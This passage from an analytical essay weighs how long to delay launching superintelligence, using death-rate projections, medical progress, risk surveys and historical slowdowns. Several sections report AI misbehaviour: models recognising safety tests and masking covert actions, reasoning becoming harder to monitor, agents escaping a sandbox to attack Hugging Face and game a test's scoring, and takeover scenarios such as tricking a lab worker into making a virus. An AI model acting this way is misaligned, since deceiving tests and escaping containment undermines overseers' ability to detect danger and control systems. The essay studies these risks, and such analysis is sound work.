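The UN-based figures are slightly too high because the projections include the deaths of children not yet born. The death rate of people now alive stays below Bostrom's 2.5 percent for the next 40 years.

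Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Replacing the 2.5 percent death rate in Bostrom's launch rule with the actual rate of 0.76 percent lowers the highest risk worth taking from 18.6 to 6.1 percent and lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to about 20. Bostrom did not publish this calculation.

Twenty years is too long, however, because the rule depends on the death rate at the time of launch, and that rate rises as today's population ages. With the rising rates from the table, the best wait is about 16 years.

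| Launch risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait at Bostrom's 2.5% | Best wait at a constant 0.76% | Best wait as today's population ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years | 16 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 24 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 1% | launch now | 25 years | 9 years |

The correction makes the most difference where the best choice in Bostrom's model is a short wait or none. At a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the best wait rises from 8 months to 9 years. At a 50 percent risk, the slowest safety progress that justifies any delay drops from about 2.3 to about 0.6 percent a year.

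It also narrows the gap between what is best for people now alive and what is best for humanity. In the 50 percent example, Binder's rule for humanity gives a wait of 38 years. At Bostrom's death rate, that wait leaves people now alive with 62 percent of the life expectancy they could have had. At the projected rates, it leaves them with about 80 percent, or roughly 880 of a possible 1,110 years.

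Launching after Bostrom's 9.4 years instead of 16 would lower the life expectancy of people now alive by only about 4 percent, so the shorter wait need not be a serious mistake for them. The correction is also smaller for impatient people. If they discount the future by 3 percent a year and expect life after launch to be twice as good, the best wait grows only from 6.7 years to about 10, because they would want an early launch even if few people were dying.

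### How soon a launch would save lives

These calculations assume that the death rate falls to one in 1,400 on the day of the launch, but Bostrom gives reasons to doubt such a sudden drop. He expects that systems slightly short of superintelligence would not reduce deaths quickly, because many new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then need more time to reach patients around the world. A superintelligence might design better treatments, but they would still have to work in human bodies, and somebody would still have to make and deliver them.

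Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) sets out the best-known case for rapid progress. He predicts that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of advances in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as systems more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields, running as millions of copies. He imagines them doing a biologist's whole job, including planning experiments and inventing methods as well as analysing data.

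Amodei does not expect this to happen immediately. Experiments have to wait for cells and animals to grow, useful data may be missing, and living systems are hard to predict. Laws and people's habits also slow progress. He thinks intelligence can find ways around many of these obstacles over time, and he already accounts for them in his estimate of a tenfold speed-up. He argues that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work, since researchers need many patients and a long time to detect a small effect. A drug with a large effect could pass more quickly, as the Covid-19 vaccines did.

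The usual pace is much slower. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, reported in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021) that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to go from the first phase of human trials to approval. Only about 8 percent of the drugs that entered trials were approved. AI could help a great deal by choosing candidates more likely to succeed. But if each trial still took as long as before, the first large fall in deaths might come a decade after the launch.

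Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, illustrates where AI already saves time. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for further testing about 18 months after choosing the protein. The human trials took years. Xu, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported an early trial in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. They gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

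The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. Showing whether the drug helps people live longer would take a larger and longer trial. The example supports Amodei's view that AI can speed up discovery, but it doesn't show whether the later stages can go ten times as fast.

Delay does harm even if trials are slow. Suppose treatments always arrive ten years after launch. Moving the launch from 2027 to 2028 would then move the treatments from 2037 to 2038, and people who died in between would miss them. The UN projects 76 million deaths for 2037, so the loss would be larger than it is at today's death toll, and the break-even reduction in risk would rise from 0.76 to about 0.9 percentage points. If the treatments arrived gradually, the loss would be spread over several years but would be no smaller in total.

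Slow trials make delay less harmful only if people use the wait to shorten them. Governments could enlarge trial networks and build factories in advance, and researchers could look for early signs in the blood that reliably show whether a treatment is working. If a year of this preparation brought the treatments forward by a year, nobody would miss a cure because of the delay.

The break-even reduction depends more directly on the share of deaths that the new medicine would prevent. If it prevented half of them, the break-even reduction would fall by half, to 0.38 percentage points. Forecasts of what the medicine could achieve vary widely. Amodei suggests that a century's worth of progress could double the human lifespan to about 150 years, just as life expectancy nearly doubled during the twentieth century. He acknowledges that much of the earlier gain came from preventing early deaths,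 especially in childhood, so repeating it would take a different kind of medicine.

Recent progress has been slower. World life expectancy rose from 66.4 years in 2000 to 73.8 in 2026, according to Statistics Times. A century at that pace would add about 28 years, far short of a doubling. Bostrom's 1,400 years would require that people stop becoming more likely to die as they grow older. Progress at the recent pace, however long it continued, would not achieve this without a treatment for ageing itself.

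### Whether narrower AI would be enough

If less powerful AI could produce the same cures, people could delay superintelligence without giving them up. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes this case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the most dangerous systems are those that combine high intelligence, broad abilities and the capacity to act on their own. He proposes that society refuse to build systems that are strong in all three and instead develop Tool AI, his term for systems that stay under human control and do particular kinds of work. He believes these tools could provide most of what people hope to get from AI, including medical advances.

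Existing systems give him some support. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind developed, can do little besides predict the shapes of proteins, but it is useful to biologists worldwide. Insilico also found rentosertib without a superintelligence. Many of the steps that slow medicine down, such as recruiting patients and watching for side effects, do not need a more intelligent machine.

The disagreement with Amodei is about who runs the research. If skilled people must direct every tool, the number of skilled people limits how many projects can run. Amodei's predicted tenfold speed-up depends on removing that limit by having AI direct the research. But an AI that can run a whole research programme has much of the breadth and independence that Aguirre wants to rule out. Narrower AI would therefore probably bring medical progress more slowly than Amodei predicts, even if it made researchers much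 more productive.

Ageing is the hardest test of Aguirre's argument. A drug like rentosertib acts on one disease, and an 85-year-old who recovers from cancer still faces heart disease and dementia. Curing diseases one at a time can therefore add years to people's lives, but not centuries. Researchers would have to slow or reverse many kinds of bodily decline together to achieve the very long lives in Bostrom's model, and narrow tools may not be able to do that.

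Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could develop a treatment against ageing, or how quickly. A trial of such a treatment must follow people long enough to see whether they age more slowly, unless researchers have a reliable measure of ageing that changes sooner. Amodei guesses that such a measure may be the most important thing still missing. Researchers could start looking for one now with existing tools.

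Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could come from weaker AI, from specialised uses of an advanced system that its developers have not widely released, or from ordinary research. He finds this more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. The specialised uses deserve more attention than he gives them, because they fit his own plan to build the system quickly and pause before releasing it. During the pause, developers could use the system in medicine under close supervision, and patients would begin to benefit before the wide release that counts as the launch in the models. But a system able to solve ageing might already be able to escape supervision.

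Aguirre's argument is therefore strongest for particular diseases and weakest for ageing. If narrower AI could prevent a quarter of the deaths that superintelligence would prevent, the break-even reduction in risk would fall from 0.76 to 0.57 percentage points. It would fall to zero only if narrower AI could prevent all of those deaths.

### How better medicine makes waiting cheaper

Medicine could reduce what people lose by waiting even if it doesn't cure ageing. In the example where the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, halving the projected death rates would lengthen the best wait from 16 years to about 21. The risk at launch would then be roughly 5 percent instead of 9.

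Bostrom tried an extreme case in which the death rate falls to one in 1,400 as soon as superintelligence exists, even before anyone launches it. The best pause became longer, but not dramatically, partly because most of the safety progress in that version of his model comes early in the pause. When he lowered the discount rate from 3 to 1.5 percent, the pauses grew longer, especially where the initial risk was very high.

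He expects that a sudden change in death rates around the arrival of superintelligence would more likely be for the worse. This worry is reasonable for a pause of a year or two, but less persuasive for a wait of 15 or 20 years, which is long enough for treatments now in early trials to reach patients.

DaystarEld criticised Bostrom for not estimating the chance of a breakthrough against ageing. That chance matters more at the actual death rate than at Bostrom's higher one, because more people now alive would live long enough to benefit. On the UN's projections, at least 82 percent of them will still be alive in 20 years and 71 percent in 30. At Bostrom's rate, the shares would be 61 and 47 percent.

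Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of such a breakthrough. If it were 5 percent a year, the best wait in the same example would grow from 16 years to about 19.

How much medicine improves during a pause depends partly on what the pause stops. If a ban were broad enough to stop researchers from building better medical tools, more people would die in each further year of waiting than under a narrower ban.

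## How large the risk is, and whether time reduces it

The calculations so far of how long to wait use illustrative figures: an initial risk of catastrophe at launch of 20, 50 or 80 percent, falling by 1 or 10 percent a year. Surveys and forecasting panels give some idea of the initial risk. Nobody has directly measured how fast it falls, and the evidence on that comes from scattered results in AI laboratories.

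### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The best-known survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth round of a series that began in 2016. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. It asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent.

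In the 2023 round, the same question had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among 1,321 respondents, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The doubling of the median by 2024 overstates the change in opinion, since the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a few answers can move the median a lot. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the 2024 question, 51 percent of 1,489 respondents gave 10 percent or more, so the median would have fallen below 10 percent if two in a hundred had answered below 10 percent instead. Respondents also disagreed very widely. In the pooled 2024 data, 26 percent gave at least 25 percent, and answers in the 2023 round ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

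Nine in ten of the researchers invited did not reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had read the 2023 questions and declined because many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that everyone who completed the survey answered about extinction-like outcomes in two different ways, across four question versions. The 2023 medians were 5 percent for three versions and 10 percent for the other, so one odd wording is unlikely to have produced the result. But people who find the subject silly may still have ignored the invitation. Even if everyone who did not reply put the risk at zero, the mean among all those invited would be about 1.4 percent.

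The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs panels that include superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions. In its 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent.

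The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which forecasts AI's effects several times a year. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round from May and June 2026, in which experts estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans.

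| Who answered | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment, no date | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI Impacts, 1,321 researchers | 2023 | the same | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| FRI tournament, AI experts | 2022 | extinction from AI by 2100 | median 3% |
| FRI tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | the same | median 0.38% |
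| FRI collaboration, concerned experts | – | existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| FRI collaboration, sceptics | – | the same | 0.12% |
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | median 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | May–June 2026 | the same | median 10% |

Some much higher estimates of catastrophic AI risk include far smaller events, so they can't be used as estimates of launch risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 report on a survey of 272 experts, respondents judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, where a loss of more than $100 billion would count as catastrophic. LEAP experts gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

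Estimates depend on who is asked as much as on how the question is worded. When the organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk put a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question to their audience, the median answer was around 50 percent. People from the AI laboratories also give high figures, but those who speak publicly are not a random sample. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50 percent without giving a time frame, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates or slows development. According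 to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, whose makers recruited participants through their own contacts and concede that the sample is unrepresentative.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. Their 10% figure matches the result of the best-known published poll, which was probably in their training data, so it adds no evidence about the risk.

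Geoffrey Hinton calls a 10 percent risk within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but says in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research that Yoshua Bengio chairs, does not settle on a number. Experts disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and how people will use them, and there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

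### From a survey answer to a launch risk

The answers to these questions estimate the overall chance of a catastrophe, not launch risk, because they already account for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent, and the chance that superintelligence arrives by then at 50 percent, is in effect putting the launch risk at 20 percent.

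The answers also reflect whatever safety work the respondent expects before the launch. In AI Impacts' latest round, the typical researcher gave even odds that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Suppose a researcher expects a launch that year with a 10 percent risk. If safety work achieves nothing, launching in 2026 would carry the same risk. If safety work reduces the risk by 5 percent a year, the risk of launching in 2026 would be about 23 percent, and if it reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, 54 percent. People who are hopeful about safety research should therefore consider an immediate launch far more dangerous than their survey answer suggests.

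When the models use the surveyed figures as the risk of launching today, those figures are more likely too low than too high. How far they understate the risk depends on how fast safety improves, which none of the surveys covered.

### The arguments at the two ends

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that disaster is close to certain if developers build superhuman AI by present methods. They see nothing that would stop AI at the human level. They say engineers cannot inspect a neural network's plans, because developers train it rather than design it part by part. They also argue that once a system can rewrite itself, the goals developers trained it for will no longer be the ones that matter. A system that pursued other goals and was much more capable than people would then have the means to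 wipe them out. Soares told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he considers literally everyone dying "the most likely outcome".

Their claim assumes present methods. They think more years of the same methods would hardly lower the risk, and that it would stay near its maximum until somebody made a breakthrough in how to build AI or how to see inside it.

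Critics question both the reasoning and the practicalities. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable and that this one can't be tested. That is a good reason to distrust a confident estimate of 95 percent, but a confident 0.1 percent is just as hard to test, and a claim can be untestable without being improbable. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, argues more directly that the risk is low. He says that building a lethal virus requires the right sequence, temperature, order and environment, and that a single error makes the whole process fail. If it were easy, he argues, drug design would be easy too. Some LEAP forecasters add that smaller disasters would probably come first and prompt governments to take protective measures before anything killed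 a tenth of humanity.

Xing argues by multiplying the chances of each step. If a plan has five stages and each has an even chance of working, the plan succeeds about 3 percent of the time. The reply is that a superintelligence could try many plans, or get help. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that it might trick a laboratory worker into making the virus, and Hinton mentions "countless other ways". But all these plans require a system that wants people out of the way and escapes notice while it prepares. If the plans were independent and each had a 3 percent chance, at least one of twenty would succeed nearly half the time. If the conditions they share have only a 5 percent chance of holding, no number of plans can raise the overall chance of success above 5 percent.

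So the practical obstacles matter less than they first seem to, and the dispute is mainly about whether training produces systems with dangerous aims that nobody detects. Yudkowsky and Soares have a serious argument that it could. But to be nearly certain of catastrophe, they must also assume that researchers won't learn to detect such aims in time, and they have much less evidence for that.

### How far to trust the forecasts

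Forecasters have repeatedly had to bring forward their predictions of AI progress. In AI Impacts' surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute remarked, in connection with *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a 2026 round of LEAP, that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

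These forecasts are unreliable partly because answers depend on how questions are worded. In the 2024 survey, researchers who were asked when every occupation would be automatable gave a date of 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task, although the two seem to describe nearly the same achievement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the selection of people already optimistic about the field's potential. FRI also corrected its report *Introducing LEAP*, which had wrongly presented the result of one question as a probability.

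If forecasters underestimate how fast AI will progress, they probably underestimate the risk as well, and the LEAP figures show by how much. An expert who puts the risk at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, and who gives rapid progress a one-in-four chance, puts the overall risk at 4 percent. Raising that chance to three in four would bring the overall risk to 8 percent, and even certainty about rapid progress would bring it only to 10 percent. A mistake about speed could therefore explain a few-fold error, but not the gap between 0.12 and 20 percent in FRI's smaller study.

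FRI had the two groups look for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds, but neither group moved far towards the other. Learning the answer to the best question they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all its questions, about half of the variation comes from experts' own uncertainty and about half from their disagreement with one another.

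The forecasts show that many informed people who have thought about the question don't regard the risk as negligible, but we can't tell from them whether 10 percent is more accurate than 2 or 40 percent. Superforecasters earned their good records on questions that resolved within a year or two, about events with many precedents, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

### How fast the risk would have to fall

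Uncertainty about the starting risk would matter less if the rate of safety progress were known. The next table shows how far launch risk would have to fall, as a share of its current level, to make a one-year delay worthwhile. For people now alive, the calculation uses the actual death rate of 0.76 percent and assumes that a successful launch would end all deaths. For humanity, it uses Binder's background risk of 0.1 percent.

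| Launch risk today | Similar to the estimate of | Fall needed in one year, for people now alive | Fall needed in one year, for humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | FRI's superforecasters | no fall is enough | 26% |
| 3% | FRI's AI experts | 25% | 3.2% |
| 10% | the median in AI Impacts' survey | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| 20% | FRI's concerned experts | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| 50% | Irving | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 95% | near-certain disaster | 0.04% | 0.005% |

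For someone whose risk estimate is at either end of the table, the rate at which safety work reduces the risk hardly matters. At 0.38 percent, people who count only those now alive should not wait even if one year of work removed the whole risk, and at 50 percent almost any progress justifies a year's delay. For estimates in between, which many of the surveyed researchers hold, the decision depends on whether safety work cuts the risk by 2 percent or 10 percent a year.

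LEAP's estimates can be used to check the last column. In the rapid-progress world, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15 percent from any cause and 10 percent from AI. That leaves roughly 5 percent for everything else, or about 0.07 percent a year. These figures cover disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, most of which would fall far short of extinction. Binder's 0.1 percent is therefore probably too high, and if so, waiting would be worthwhile even with slower progress than the table requires.

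The panel's two scenarios also come closer than any other survey result to an estimate of the rate at which the risk falls. Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. If the slow world reaches superintelligence 20 years after the rapid one, and those years account for the whole fivefold difference in risk, the risk would be falling by 7.7 percent a year. The rate would be 14.9 percent with a gap of 10 years and 3.9 percent with a gap of 40. FRI did not ask when superintelligence would arrive in the slow world, and some experts surely gave a low risk because they thought it might not arrive this century. The true rate implied by their answers is therefore probably lower and, like the estimates of risk, is still only opinion.

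### What laboratory results show about the rate

Work on particular failures has gone well. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers at Anthropic, which are AI systems that do research on other models, had mitigated ten targeted failures. If AI systems can do this kind of work, the amount of safety research no longer depends only on the number of skilled people, and risk could fall much faster each year than past experience suggests.

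But a failure can be a target only if somebody has already noticed it and can measure it. The failures that would make a launch fatal may be ones that nobody has seen, or that appear only in systems more capable than any now running. We can also infer little about how much of the risk was removed by mitigating ten failures, because nobody knows whether there are a dozen dangerous ones or thousands.

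Other results point the opposite way. Current models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers check it, or have another model check it, for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. Safety researchers had kept working, but one of their more useful methods had become less effective because the model had changed.

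Anthropic's own ratings moved in the same direction. Between two models in 2026, it raised its assessment of overall risk from "very low" to "low". This is a company's judgment of its own products, and the change is one step on a scale with no numbers. The rating also covers the risk from existing models, not the risk of launching a superintelligence. Hubinger calls the risk from present models low, as quoted in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, but puts the risk over the coming decade at more than 10 percent. The change in rating is compatible with a falling launch risk, if researchers learned more from the new model than from the old one. But it counts against the idea that each year of work makes AI safer.

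Outside researchers have not become less worried either. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, and 30.4 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would become a major risk to humanity within five years, while another 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, said in September that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). If safety had been steadily catching up with capability, at least some of the people who follow it closely would probably have noticed.

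### Safety from time and safety from better models

These results seem contradictory because "a year of safety progress" covers two kinds of work. Some work needs only time. Researchers can study existing models, try out ways to inspect them, and write standards, while governments pass laws and train inspectors. Other work needs stronger models, either to study, because they fail in ways that weaker ones don't, or to use as assistants. Researchers get both time and stronger models in an ordinary year of development, but only time during a pause on training.

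Suppose the launch risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year while developers keep producing new models, but by only 3 percent a year when researchers have to work with the old ones. Five ordinary years would reduce the risk to 29.5 percent, while a five-year pause would reduce it only to 42.9 percent. A pause would have to last about 17 years to match five ordinary years. Applying a rate from the recent history of AI safety to a pause would therefore overstate how much the pause reduces the risk. Some of the earlier tables could lead readers to make this mistake, since they apply one steady rate to any kind of waiting.

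Amodei's doubts about slowing down in 2023 rest on this distinction, and so does Bostrom's advice to pause only after building the system.

Automated researchers narrow the gap between the two kinds of progress. If existing models can already do useful safety work, researchers could keep using them during a pause on training, running as many as their computers allow. The more capable the models were when the pause began, the more each year of it would achieve. A law that also took the computers away, or banned AI from doing any kind of AI research, would remove much of this benefit.

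Stronger models also bring new dangers, as GPT-6 Astra did. The ordinary rate of 10 percent leaves these out if it counts only what researchers learn. During a pause on training, developers would keep models whose reasoning is easier to read. They could use the time before the next model removes that advantage to look for methods that work without it. If each new generation taught researchers enough to cut the risk by a tenth, but made the systems so much harder to oversee that the risk rose by an eighth, the net effect would be a rise of about 1 percent per generation. Even the slow 3 percent reduction during a pause would then be better. Nobody knows which of these examples is closer to the truth, and the record of 2026 gives some support to each.

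### What it means to pass a safety test

Repeated tests could measure how fast the risk falls, provided that systems behave the same way in tests as they do elsewhere. For example, if systems misbehaved in 10 percent of tests one year and 5 percent the next, the risk would seem to have halved.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained models to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information or secretly breaking a rule. In OpenAI's o3 model, the share of tests with a covert action fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. Taken at face value, that is a thirtyfold improvement from one round of training, far faster than any rate in the launch models. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made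 covert actions less frequent. Some of the improvement therefore came from the models recognising the tests, and the researchers could not determine exactly how much.

An example shows how quickly a test becomes less reliable as dangerous systems become more likely to recognise it. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and does not recognise the test, it fails 80 percent of the time. Safe systems and dangerous systems that recognise the test always pass.

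| How often a dangerous system recognises the test | Chance that it is dangerous after it passes |
|---|---|
| never | 4.8% |
| half the time | 13.0% |
| nine times in ten | 18.7% |

In the last row, the examiners learn almost nothing from a pass, though a failure would still be conclusive in every row. So as models get better at spotting tests, good results become less informative, and a run of improving scores becomes ambiguous. Bostrom's estimate of the value of testing does not account for this.

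An incident in July 2026 shows that bad results still turn up. OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking abilities and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that they did so mainly to learn how the test was scored and to outwit it, SMARTmania reports. Nobody had planned to measure that tendency. Developers learned more from the failure than they would have from a clean pass, and they learned it while the damage was still small. The optimists among LEAP's forecasters count on this kind of early warning. This warning came from systems that were trying to beat the test and did not hide it well.

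Researchers could develop better tests during a delay, even without stronger models. They can make tests harder to distinguish from real use, or read a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. Such work would lower the launch risk only indirectly, by helping people judge when to hold a system back. It would also let researchers measure how much the risk falls each year, which is the most important missing number in choosing between waiting one year and waiting ten.

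## What slowdowns have cost and bought

People have slowed other technologies because they feared harm, and some of those delays are old enough for us to judge their effects. AI developers began pausing only in the summer of 2026, and only for days or weeks at a time, so the older cases are better evidence of what people lose in a long delay. But none of the older technologies could have wiped out humanity at once.

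### Genetic engineering, 1974–75

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg dropped the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

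The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments thought to be more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into formal guidelines in 1976. Researchers also bred a weakened strain of *E. coli* that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

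The halt seems to have done little harm. The first medicine made with the new technique, human insulin, reached American patients in 1982, and until then most diabetics could use insulin from pigs and cattle. The halt may have done more harm to children who lacked growth hormone. Until 1985, doctors treated them with hormone taken from human corpses, and some later died of a brain disease it carried. If the halt delayed the safer version made with the new technique by even a few months, it may have led to more of these deaths, but nobody can tell whether it did, because ten years of work followed.

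No one has identified an accident that the halt prevented. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments since Asilomar had been a hazard to public health. But the delay gave researchers time to find out how dangerous the work was. Scientists at the NIH put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found the virus far less infectious in that form. The NIH had begun to relax its rules by 1979.

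This is the most encouraging precedent for a short pause, but the scientists had advantages that AI developers lack. Few laboratories could do the work, hardly any money depended on it yet, and scientists could study the feared accident on a small scale in mice. The danger also turned out to be slight, so the outcome would probably have been good even without a pause.

### Reactors that nobody built

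The slowdown in nuclear power lasted far longer. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American regulators demanded many changes to reactors, including some already half built. Companies cancelled dozens of projects, and between the late 1970s and 2013 they began building no new reactors in the United States that they later finished. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt the industry, so safety rules explain only part of the slowdown.

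Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels in electricity generation, and caused about 4,900 deaths. For the last ten years of that period, they estimated that it prevented 76,000 deaths a year. The range was 19,000 to 300,000 because it is uncertain how many people a given amount of air pollution kills.

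These are deaths averted by the reactors that companies built, but the same method can estimate the deaths caused by delay. Kharecha and Hansen assume about 28.7 deaths for each terawatt-hour of electricity from coal and 0.07 for each from nuclear power. A large reactor produces around 8 terawatt-hours a year, so each year's delay in replacing coal with one causes about 230 deaths. *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (Lang, 2017) estimates that up to 9.5 million deaths would have been avoided if reactors had kept spreading and getting cheaper as fast as they did before the late 1960s. That estimate assumes the early trend would have continued for decades.

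Germany is a clearer test case, because it closed about half its nuclear capacity within months of the Fukushima accident in 2011. Coal replaced much of the lost power, and Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

The slowdown's effect on safety is harder to estimate. American reactors broke down less often in the two decades after Three Mile Island, partly because of the new rules and partly because operators began to share what they learned. The World Health Organization attributes up to about 4,000 eventual deaths to Chernobyl among the people most exposed. Even if the new rules had prevented another accident that deadly, the number of lives saved would be small compared with the number of deaths from coal.

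So the nuclear slowdown probably caused many more deaths than it prevented, and it is the best historical evidence for people who fear that caution about AI will do the same. But it is limited as a guide to AI because the death estimates average past harm. Kharecha and Hansen could calculate that average over thousands of reactor-years because the worst accidents had already happened and left survivors to count the dead. A technology that could kill everyone has a perfect safety record until it fails, so an average of its past harm would leave out the outcome that matters most.

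### Slower drug approval

In September 1960 a company asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, kept asking for better evidence of safety. The FDA still had not approved the drug by late 1961, when doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. That delay of little more than a year spared thousands of families. About 10,000 affected children were born worldwide, but only 17 in the United States, where some doctors had received samples.

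Congress responded in 1962 with a law that made companies prove their drugs effective as well as safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Research in Britain, which had no such law, also produced fewer new drugs, though the decline there was smaller. The law therefore probably caused only part of the fall in the United States.

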